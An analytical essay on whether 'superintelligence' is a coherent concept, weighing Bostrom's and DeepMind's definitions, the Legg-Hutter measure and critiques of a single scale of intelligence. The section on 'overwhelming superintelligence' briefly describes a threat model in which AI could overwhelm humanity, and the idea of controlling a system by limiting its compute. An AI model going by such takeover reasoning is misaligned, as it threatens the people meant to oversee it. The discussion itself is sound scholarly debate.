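# Is "artificial superintelligence" a useful concept when AI is already superhuman in many domains?

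## What "superintelligence" means and how it differs from superhuman skill in some domains

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and philosophers, AI companies and legislators have since used the term, or similar ones, for the point at which humans are no longer the most capable thinkers. ASI is a much stronger notion than superhuman skill in a domain, which only requires a system to outperform the best humans at one kind of task. Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, and chess programs have been superhuman at chess since the late 1990s.

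Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, but nobody considers them superintelligent. The most capable general-purpose AI models of 2026, called frontier models, are harder to classify because they can solve problems from research mathematics and still fail at some ordinary work on a computer. They may be partly superintelligent, or that phrase may make no more sense than "partly the tallest person in the room". The answer depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the definitions differ more than their similar wording suggests.

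### The definitions of Good and Bostrom

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the first influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, treats Good's definition as a definition of superintelligence under an older name.

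Good's argument, though, only requires a machine to surpass people at one of the activities in his definition, designing machines. A machine that outdid every engineer at this but wrote poetry badly would not be ultraintelligent, yet it would satisfy the premise from which the explosion follows. In the same years, Good thought machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination.

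The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the modern term "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, from creative work in science to wisdom and social skills. By the definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an intellect of any kind qualifies if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all the domains that interest us. He left open how such an intellect would be built and whether it would be conscious.

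Deep Fritz, a strong chess program of its day, is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition because it is smart only within chess. He did allow for domain-specific superintelligence, provided the writer states the restriction. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best current human minds in engineering but might do nothing else. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, put two real systems in this class: the chess computer Deep Blue and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. In Bostrom's vocabulary, a model that far outstripped every mathematician could be a mathematical superintelligence, but that skill alone would not make it a superintelligence without qualification. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Bostrom says he cares about the unrestricted kind because further and more profound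 issues arise only with machines general enough to "substitute for humans across the board".

He also split superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, but much faster. At ten thousand times the speed of a brain, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter, by at least as much as people are smarter than chimpanzees. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

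These three forms of superintelligence are very different achievements. A machine that thinks like an ordinary person, but ten thousand times faster, only has thoughts that an ordinary person could have had, given enough time. Bostrom points out that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two. He concedes that present-day humanity could also develop the technology for all three, if people can eventually build a superintelligence at all. On this account, the three forms differ from us in that they would develop it sooner.

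### Four blanks in every definition

Each of these definitions describes a system that is better than certain humans, at certain tasks, by a certain margin. Each also has to settle whether "a system" means one machine or many working together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which requires superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks of human interest, explicitly raises the questions of which tasks and which humans, but leaves detailed discussion of them outside its scope. Other writers make these choices without comment. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for instance, describes a superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can.

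| Definition | Which tasks | Which humans | What margin | One or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | all intellectual activities | any person, however clever | "far" | one machine |
| Bostrom (1998) | practically every field | the best human brains | "much" | one intellect; companies do not count |
| Bostrom (2014), general | virtually all domains of interest | "humans" | "greatly" | any intellect |
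| Bostrom (2014), collective form | many very general domains | any current cognitive system, institutions included | "vastly" | many intellects together |
| *Keep the Future Human* | intellectual feats in general | any person or collection of people | feats beyond them all | open |

Good's definition covers all tasks, while Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions without saying how many. Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of the book, also quotes him as requiring superiority only across "many very general cognitive domains", a looser phrase that Bostrom concedes is vague. A system could meet that requirement without being superior in virtually all domains. People can also disagree about what counts as a single domain. Stockfish, a chess engine that no human can hope to beat, misjudges certain fortresses, positions where the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break.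 A commenter on *Generalisation isn't actually that important* argues from such cases that the engine does not understand chess better than people do. Stockfish is superhuman at chess as a whole, but it has a gap if fortress positions count as a separate domain.

Which humans AI is compared with matters just as much. *Keep the Future Human* denies that a "human level" exists, partly because people differ so widely in their ability to do any given kind of cognitive work. The bar is much higher for the best living specialist than for the median adult, and much higher again for a whole research institution. The comparison also needs a date. Bostrom sets his bar for collective superintelligence at early twenty-first-century performance, and remarks that present-day humanity might already come close to being a collective superintelligence by a Pleistocene baseline.

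Bostrom says that "much", the word he uses for the margin, means something like "multiple orders of magnitude", and he trusts the reader to interpret it sensibly. That is clear enough for speed, which has a unit, but not for quality. As the reading-group guide also notes, it is not obvious how one would multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor.

Bostrom changed his position on whether a group can be a superintelligence. In 1998 he ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he counted an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, with a million times the Earth's population and no better technology for working together. If one Newton or Einstein arises per ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at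 once, and its civilisation is a loosely integrated collective superintelligence. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* objected that science does not scale like this because, by his own tallies, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The tallies were unpublished, so the exchange settles little, but the question matters for software because a company with one capable model can run many copies of it.

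### Uneven machines and single thresholds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, lies between skill in one domain and superintelligence. Definitions of AGI also vary in which humans they use as the standard. *From AGI to ASI* uses the median human, and *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but without the margin over humans that he required. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight notions of generality in machine learning alone. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus about goals, and they make the same criticism of "superintelligence".

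One way to avoid the argument about words is to use a capability profile, which lists a system's level of performance in each domain. *A Definition of AGI* does this for ten domains from a psychological model of human cognition, and measures them with tests adapted from ones made for people. Current models do well in domains that depend on knowledge but have serious deficits in some more basic abilities.

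The usual name for this unevenness is jaggedness, from the "jagged technological frontier" that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described in 2023 after a field experiment with management consultants who used AI. The term is relative to what humans find easy or hard, and human abilities would look jagged if the standard were a pocket calculator. Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, later proposed the term "Jagged AGI" for the leading models of spring 2025. He called them superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often takes human expertise to find out where they can be trusted (quoted in Willison, 2025).

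Bostrom, who helped shape the older vocabulary, expected early AIs to have very different strengths and weaknesses from ours, though he thought they could eventually overcome any initial weakness. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise predicts that AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it is human-level at all of them. If this is right, we are unlikely to see a system that is only just human-level at everything.

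AGI and superintelligence are both threshold terms, which divide systems or periods into before and after a single level. A profile has a separate score for each domain, so reducing it to one threshold loses information. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports results from the ten-domain framework as single totals: 27% for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 57% for GPT-5, released in 2025. These totals show that the models improved a great deal, but not in which domains. The same paper uses three levels (narrow AI, AGI and ASI) and reports that most experts still count ChatGPT as narrow, alongside Siri and Alexa, although the paper defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single function. ChatGPT seems to be classed as narrow mainly because none of the three levels describes a system with broad but uneven abilities.

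### One invented system, three verdicts

Suppose we test an AI system in six domains. In each, the median adult scores 50, the best living specialist scores 100, and the scale has no upper limit.

| Domain | Score | Better than the median adult? | Better than the best specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 180 | yes | yes |
| Programming | 150 | yes | yes |
| Factual recall | 190 | yes | yes |
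| Persuasive writing | 120 | yes | yes |
| Office work on a computer | 60 | yes | no |
| Running a project for months | 40 | no | no |

An analyst might average the system's scores across the six domains and count double the median adult's score as a great margin. The scores add up to 740, so the average is about 123, above the bar of 100, and the system counts as superintelligent. But this result depends on how the analyst divides the domains. If office work is split into five domains (email, spreadsheets and so on), each with a score of 60, the ten scores add up to 980 and the average drops to 98, so the same system no longer counts as superintelligent.

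A second analyst stays closer to Bostrom. She reads "virtually all" as at least five of the six domains and requires a score of 150, which is 50% above the best specialist's. Only mathematics, programming and factual recall pass, so the system is not a superintelligence, though she may call it one in each of those three domains if she states the restriction. Her answer is more robust than the average was. Even if any lead over the best specialist were enough, only persuasive writing would be added, and four of six is still too few. A rule in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, is stricter about weak spots. It requires a superhuman AGI to outperform a representative rational player in some games and never do worse than that player in any. If the median adult takes that player's place, the single score of 40 disqualifies the system.

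A third analyst asks how a hundred thousand copies working together would compare with the best human organisations. The table cannot settle this, because every score in it describes one copy. Copies could divide the office work and check one another, which might raise the score of 60 considerably. On a project in which each step depends on the last, adding copies might help very little. He will not know how they compare until he tests the copies as a group.

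The three analysts agree about every number in the table but disagree about how to fill the blanks in the definition: which tasks, which humans, what margin and how many copies. Until someone specifies these, the question of whether a 2026 model is "partly superintelligent" has no answer. Even a precise definition may be of little use. *From AGI to ASI* formally defines Universal AI as the theoretical agent with the highest possible average performance across all computable tasks, but this definition would not help anyone decide whether to release a particular model. A vague concept can still be useful, as "adult" is in law because legislators set the line at eighteen. The question about superintelligence therefore has two parts. The first is whether some way of filling the blanks picks out a definite kind of system without depending on choices as arbitrary as how finely to divide office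 work. The second is whether the word, defined that way, helps with the particular forecast, company plan or law for which someone wants it.

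## The case for keeping the term

People who defend the word "superintelligence" generally think it doesn't need a precise definition, because the systems they have in mind would be so far ahead of humans that they would qualify under any reasonable way of filling in the blanks. A defender would say that the invented system with six scores is a borderline case, of the kind most useful words have, because whether it counted as a superintelligence depended on how an analyst divided up office work.

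### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Critics often complain that the concept treats intelligence as a single quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which warns that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. They concede that intelligence is not a simple scalar, that more computing hardware does not always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence does not always bring greater power. But all of this is true of animals as well, and humans still vastly outperform chimpanzees. If a gap that wide could open between two species without a common scale, a similar gap could open between machines and people.

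The choice of domains hardly matters when a system is far ahead in almost all of them, though it matters a lot when the system is only slightly ahead overall. Suppose the best specialist in each domain scores 100, and a successor to the invented system scores 300 in five of the six domains and 90 in the sixth, running a project for months. Its average is 265. To bring that below 100, an analyst would have to give the sixth domain more than 95% of the total weight, which nobody would find reasonable. The original system's average fell below 100 when office work's share of the list rose from a sixth to half.

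Yudkowsky and Soares say that biological brains have limitations that AI does not share, and *From AGI to ASI* lists several. Engineers can copy an AI system and everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, give it a far larger working memory, and pass what one copy learns to all the others. These advantages grow with available computing power, while a human brain stays the same size. The essay *The Problem* argues similarly and concludes that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. It predicts that weak AIs will have a mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range.

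The frontier models of 2026 fit the first half of that prediction. They would fit it equally well if AI systems were going to stay uneven indefinitely, so they are little evidence for the second half. A commenter on *The Problem* also called phrases such as "vastly outstrips" hyperbole. The history of chess partly supports each side. Programs played complete games for about forty years before one beat the world champion, so they did not pass quickly through the human range, but they then kept improving until no human had a chance against them.

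The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one species can be far more capable than another even if there is no single scale of intelligence. It doesn't show how likely such a gap is between AI and humans, and the two cases differ because people decide what AI to build and what to train it on, while chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out. The comparison also describes a gap that has already formed. Our ancestors pulled away from the other apes over millions of years, and no single generation was the first to outclass them.

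### A continuum with no sharp line

In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Tim Genewein, Shane Legg and their colleagues at Google DeepMind place AI systems on a continuum of intelligence. They see no need to fix the exact points at which AGI and ASI begin, because the two lie far apart. The lack of a first generation of ASI would therefore not be a problem for them, just as a geographer can compare villages with cities without saying how many inhabitants turn one into the other.

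One proposed definition sets AGI at the level of the median human, although the first AGI is expected to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, as current models already are. An ASI has to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. An example of such a collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group and work about ten or more times faster. If the group had twenty thousand members, the ASI would have to do better in one year than the group could with 200,000 years of combined labour.

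The comparison limits experts to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. With no limit on their tools, they could match an ASI at anything by building one and giving it the task. Experts with 2010 technology could not build one in ten years. The group of experts is roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

This bar is more specific than Bostrom's definition. It defines which humans to compare the system with and by how much the system must outperform them, and it allows a single ASI to consist of millions of copies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, may well have done more on its one problem than a whole field could have done in a decade, but it doesn't meet the bar because it is useless for almost everything else. AlphaGo, which plays Go, fails for the same reason.

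The bar for ASI is so high that it leaves a wide region between AGI and ASI. A system that matched human experts at everything but never surpassed them would fall there, though according to the paper it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. This region has no name in the paper, although a government would surely care about a machine that could do every expert's job.

The paper also considers a different definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. It rejects this definition partly because the bar could be much higher, if people with AI tools can keep contributing far into the superhuman range. The definition could also lead readers to think, wrongly, that humans would then be obsolete, when people would still have to decide which results are useful to them.

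ASI also does not mean a machine that can do anything. The paper lists limits that would apply to any machine, such as the speed of light, the time that experiments on living organisms take, and mathematical problems that no computer can solve efficiently. It leaves open whether a cure for ageing is possible within these limits.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

To call something a continuum is to say that its points come in an order, and for this the paper relies on a formula. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starting from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

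$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a job, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
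- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards after each has been multiplied by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

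Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that an agent that expects the world to be simple is reasoning well and should, on average, score higher on the measure.

The formula favours breadth over specialised skill. *Universal Intelligence* compares the chess computer Deep Blue with a very basic learner, which keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The learner usually repeats whatever has worked best and acts at random one time in ten. A toy version with three environments and invented numbers shows how it comes out ahead:

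| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess computer's reward | Basic learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game A | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Simple game B | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 20 bits | about 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

The learner's total is about 0.023 and the chess computer's is about 0.000001, so the learner scores roughly 25,000 times higher. Being perfect at one complex task adds almost nothing to the total, which agrees with the intuition behind excluding AlphaFold.

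Nobody can calculate the exact sum, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *From AGI to ASI* uses the formula to support the idea that agents can be ranked from the least intelligent to a theoretical maximum. It says that it does not use the score literally.

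A more serious objection is that the scores depend on the choice of reference machine. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and in a language with chess built in, a single symbol might describe the game. In the toy example, suppose that on a different reference machine chess takes 1 bit and the two simple games take 25 and 26 bits. The chess computer now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.00000002, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

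The choice of machine can greatly change the weight that Legg and Hutter's formula gives an environment. They thought the choice would matter little, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. That matters little for measuring program length, but their formula uses length as an exponent, so 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how much the score can depend on the reference machine. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine, can score close to zero on another. To show this, they use an environment where the first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight and makes AIXI's first action the wrong one.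 A similar choice of machine lets any computable agent, including one that does nothing, score close to the maximum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Hutter helped create the measure, and also co-wrote the strongest objection to it and the 2026 paper that appeals to it.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are unnatural, but report that nobody has found a natural one. One proposal was to choose the machines that other machines can most easily imitate, but it failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another is to accept only machines that are easy to translate into some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Some critics reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments,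 but not the appeal to Occam's razor.

One agent ranks above another under any weights if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But a defender of the term cannot use this standard to avoid choosing weights over the full set of computable environments. Another theorem by Leike and Hutter shows that for any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment rewards whatever the first does and punishes the second. Even humans do not meet the standard relative to chimpanzees, because some computable tasks reward acting exactly like a chimpanzee.

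When we say that humans outclass chimpanzees, we are considering only the tasks that matter to us. One agent can be better at every task on such a limited list, or so much better at almost all of them that only an absurd weighting would change the result. *From AGI to ASI* mentions the option of limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, and its informal definition of ASI already does so, which makes that definition easier to defend than the formula. The informal definition still depends on someone's choice of tasks, as Bostrom's does, but that choice matters less as the gap between the agents grows.

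### A vague word for something far away

Most people who use the word have no formula in mind. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that a vague term can work well as long as the thing it refers to is far away. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at its centre. When people coined the term "AGI" in the early 2000s, each AI system could do one thing, such as filter spam. Progress towards any definition of AGI meant moving in roughly the same direction, so the differences between the definitions hardly mattered.

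Differences between definitions of AGI matter now because AI has developed unevenly. Toner says the best systems satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time. In 2025 and early 2026, some serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. To predict a sudden change, Toner would replace "AGI" with specific milestones. But she thinks "superintelligence" is still useful for saying only that AI could become far more capable than it is today, because it is as far from current systems as AGI was from the systems of twenty years ago.

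Toner's defence fails once AI systems meet some people's definitions of superintelligence and not others', since she thinks this is what made "AGI" useless. The distance she describes is between concepts, and she says in a footnote that nobody knows how far away superintelligence is in time. So she could accept the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

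In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he did not say which model he meant or present specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

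As of late November, the proof was still awaiting confirmation. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that it was under scrutiny, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* still described the hypothesis as unsolved. Outlook India also reported that an unreleased version of Claude, while attempting the hypothesis, improved a related mathematical bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. This result is more modest but better supported, since two mathematicians examined it and a computer can check its proof.

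Even a correct proof would not make Claude an ASI by DeepMind's definition. Claude and a human mathematician would have solved a problem that had gone unsolved for generations, which is a remarkable achievement but in a single domain, as AlphaFold's was. LeCun's reply also has a weakness, since driving and household robotics depend on bodies and sensors as well as thought, and most definitions of superintelligence cover only cognitive tasks. His point about learning is harder to dismiss, because learning a new skill from a few hours of practice is itself a cognitive ability.

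Evidence about less spectacular work is mixed. A revised version of DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* lists what frontier systems had done by autumn 2026, often at great expense. For instance, they had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and had found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. The same paper says that current models have clear limitations in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. Earlier that year, Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that nearly anyone could still outdo AI systems at running a project that lasts longer than two or three days, such as having a contractor decorate a bathroom. That judgement may already be out of date, but the limitations in the DeepMind paper support it.

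Raj reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks models need domain-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, rather than more intelligence, to greatly surpass humanity in every field. If he is right, superintelligence may be close, but it is not here. Bostrom's definition is about how well a system performs, and a system that lacks the know-how for a field does not perform well in it.

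AI systems were still some way from superintelligence by Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions at the end of November 2026, though closer than when Toner wrote. But her argument also requires listeners to think of roughly the same kind of AI when they hear the word, and that was becoming less certain. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", while Musk used the word for a system that had produced an unconfirmed proof. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that Wang was not using the word as President Donald Trump does, as another name for AI in general.

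Some of Toner's readers had expected this. One wrote that "ASI" was already acquiring misleading definitions like those that had spoiled "AGI", and suspected that some people found it useful to claim success early. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a response to Toner, agrees with her about AGI but objects that superintelligence is not so far off in some domains. Where a computer can check the answers, developers can make a model much better by letting it use more computing power on each problem. The author does not expect this method to work everywhere, because only a fairly small part of the economy has answers that a computer can check, but still concludes that both terms have become too vague to rely on.

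### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

If the old term is losing its meaning, people could give the original idea a new name. Some people who worry about extinction from AI now use "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is overwhelmingly more capable than humanity as a whole. To keep up with it, people would have to change fundamentally, for example by enhancing their own intelligence or relying on powerful AI systems they had managed to control.

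Supporters of the new term argue that most AI systems people want to discuss are fairly general and superhuman in some ways, and that people will call these systems superintelligent even if purists object. They therefore think a more specific idea needs its own name, one too clumsy for casual conversation. "Superintelligence" can then cover milder cases, such as a large number of moderately superhuman systems under careful human control. Supporters worry about these systems too, because they might gradually gain influence or build something much stronger.

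One objection is that this abandons the existing term too easily. Bostrom's definition already excludes programs that are only good at a few tasks, and until recently hardly anyone called such programs superintelligent. Supporters of the new term answer that a machine smarter than any individual human is still much weaker than one smarter than all of humanity. They think the weaker kind could exist without everyone dying, and they want a word for the stronger kind, which they believe would kill everyone unless its builders gave it goals within a narrow safe range.

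Another objection is that "overwhelming" mixes up a system's intelligence with the world's ability to defend itself. An AI no smarter than its opponents might still overwhelm them if they were disorganised or taken by surprise. Supporters consider this an advantage of the term, because it reminds people that they can avoid the danger either by not building such a system or by making civilisation harder to overwhelm. Critics reply that these are different tasks. Someone trying to control an AI needs to know whether it is too capable to control, and they cannot learn this from a term that also depends on the state of the world's defences. The critics would also keep a separate category for AI that could not overwhelm anyone by itself but could build a system that would. In that case there is still time to prevent the second system, for example by limiting the first one's access to computing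 power.

The new term also differs from DeepMind's definition in that it can stop applying to a system that hasn't changed. DeepMind compares AI with experts who have the technology of 2010, so a system that passes that test in 2030 would still pass it in 2040. But a system that could overwhelm the world of 2030 might not overcome the better defences of 2040, and would then no longer be an overwhelming superintelligence. That makes sense in a warning about whether people could still defend themselves, but it makes the term a poor measure of how far AI has advanced.

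## The objection that intelligence is not one scale

The word "superintelligence" suggests a scale with people somewhere along it and a machine much further up. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that no such scale exists and propose that we stop sorting AI into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that intelligence is a simple scalar, but they think the gap between humans and chimpanzees shows that the word is still useful.

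### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument

The objection is to the linear model, which assumes that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, in a single order from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI starts below us, draws level as AGI and then passes us. The model doesn't specify how fast this happens, so it is compatible with an intelligence explosion. In fact, the idea of an explosion depends on the model, because a graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs a vertical axis that measures intelligence. Bostrom's book, for example, describes a system that reaches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and finally becomes a "strong superintelligence" far beyond that.

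Chilson and Schwitzgebel first object to using human intelligence as the benchmark on this scale. The benchmark shifts, since people thought of chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. It is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another. And it is arguably unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell, and they could just as well be the standard. Humans have tiny working memories, do arithmetic slowly and forget much of what they learn, so a test built around memory and arithmetic would make humans look narrow.

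These objections weaken the concept of AGI more than that of superintelligence. Claiming that AI has reached the human level requires knowing where that level is, but a system far above that level would still exceed it if it were set slightly differently.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weighting is more serious. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to the idea behind the Legg-Hutter measure. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But they deny that anyone can add up the results across that range. Suppose a researcher lists every type of cognitive task, weights each one, scores a system on all of them and combines the scores, perhaps with a rule that serious incompetence at an important task lowers the total. This method, Model X, might give the system an intelligence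 of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

Intelligence could still be one scale if different tests measured a single real quantity, just as mercury and electronic thermometers work differently but agree because both respond to temperature. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is like this. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people come prepared for a number of specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose faculty. Human vision, for instance, takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that it belongs to the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they have human-level general intelligence. Even if the tests predict wider abilities in people, they may not do so in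 machines. This argument doesn't establish whether the scores of AI systems share a common factor, which is a statistical question.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's last step is to predict where AI will be strong. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems" in a forthcoming paper, "The Global Brain Argument". These systems are superhuman at some things and fall well short of ordinary people at others. Schneider puts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 in this class. She points out that developers would have to dumb them down, as well as fix their weaknesses, to make them indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. She calls a system indistinguishable in this way "strict AGI", and warns that people who expect it to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

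Schneider's warning leaves open the possibility of superintelligence and denies only that AI will pass through a humanlike stage on the way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further. They compare the linear model to climbing a mountain, where two hikers can take different paths to the summit but both must pass the three-quarter mark. Intelligence, they say, has no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark.

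Chilson and Schwitzgebel call what AI has "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think like us. Familiarity is a matter of degree. A dog's mind is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's is the strangest we have met. Its mistakes can be strange too. For example, an image classifier that handles a huge range of pictures correctly may still take a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have used such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one brilliant performance doesn't establish broad ability. This would count against both sides of the exchange over the Riemann hypothesis, since Musk inferred superintelligence from a single proof and LeCun replied by citing a single weakness.

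In addition to the argument about measurement, Chilson and Schwitzgebel forecast that a general superintelligence is unlikely. They expect people to keep some strengths that machines lack as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. That is plausible, and Stockfish's trouble with fortresses is a small example. But although a different architecture explains why a machine's mistakes differ from ours, it doesn't imply that the machine must make many. Bostrom's "virtually all" also allows for a few lasting weaknesses, so they would have to be numerous or important to rule out superintelligence in his sense. The argument from architecture includes no estimate of their number or importance.

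Chilson and Schwitzgebel also concede that general intelligence is always relative to "the range of goals and environments of interest". This helps the other side, since Bostrom's definition has the same restriction. A government that wants to know whether machines could outdo its scientists and generals can leave out echolocation without having to justify the omission.

### Two earlier versions

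The economist Robin Hanson mocked the single scale in a June 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion", which parodies Good's intelligence explosion. The essay *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the post among his main pieces on AI. Hanson imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to make herself healthier, richer and better organised, and to make the theory itself better. After a few rounds she can make everything around her much better, and nobody can stop her.

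Hardly anyone finds this story plausible. "Better" sums up many unrelated improvements, and it reflects what people want more than anything a theorist could discover in the world. Hanson thought much the same about a comprehensive theory of intelligence. He accepted that such theories could exist but doubted that they would add great power.

Unlike better tea and better cars, better thinking in different fields might share a mechanism. An obvious candidate is inductive inference, the step from observations to general patterns, which physicists and doctors both need. No compression program can shrink every possible file, but a general-purpose one can shrink most of the documents on an ordinary computer because they contain patterns. Similarly, a general method of inference might work on the problems people actually face even if no method works on all conceivable problems. The parody shows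 that a summary word need not have a single mechanism behind it, but it can't show that intelligence lacks one.

Hanson was also criticizing the idea of an intelligence explosion more than the term "superintelligence". One person can be better than another at everything even if nobody has a theory of betterness.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. If there were a ladder of intelligence, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla on it, and nobody can. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. Kelly thinks AI will likewise produce many new kinds of mind that are "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not above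 us.

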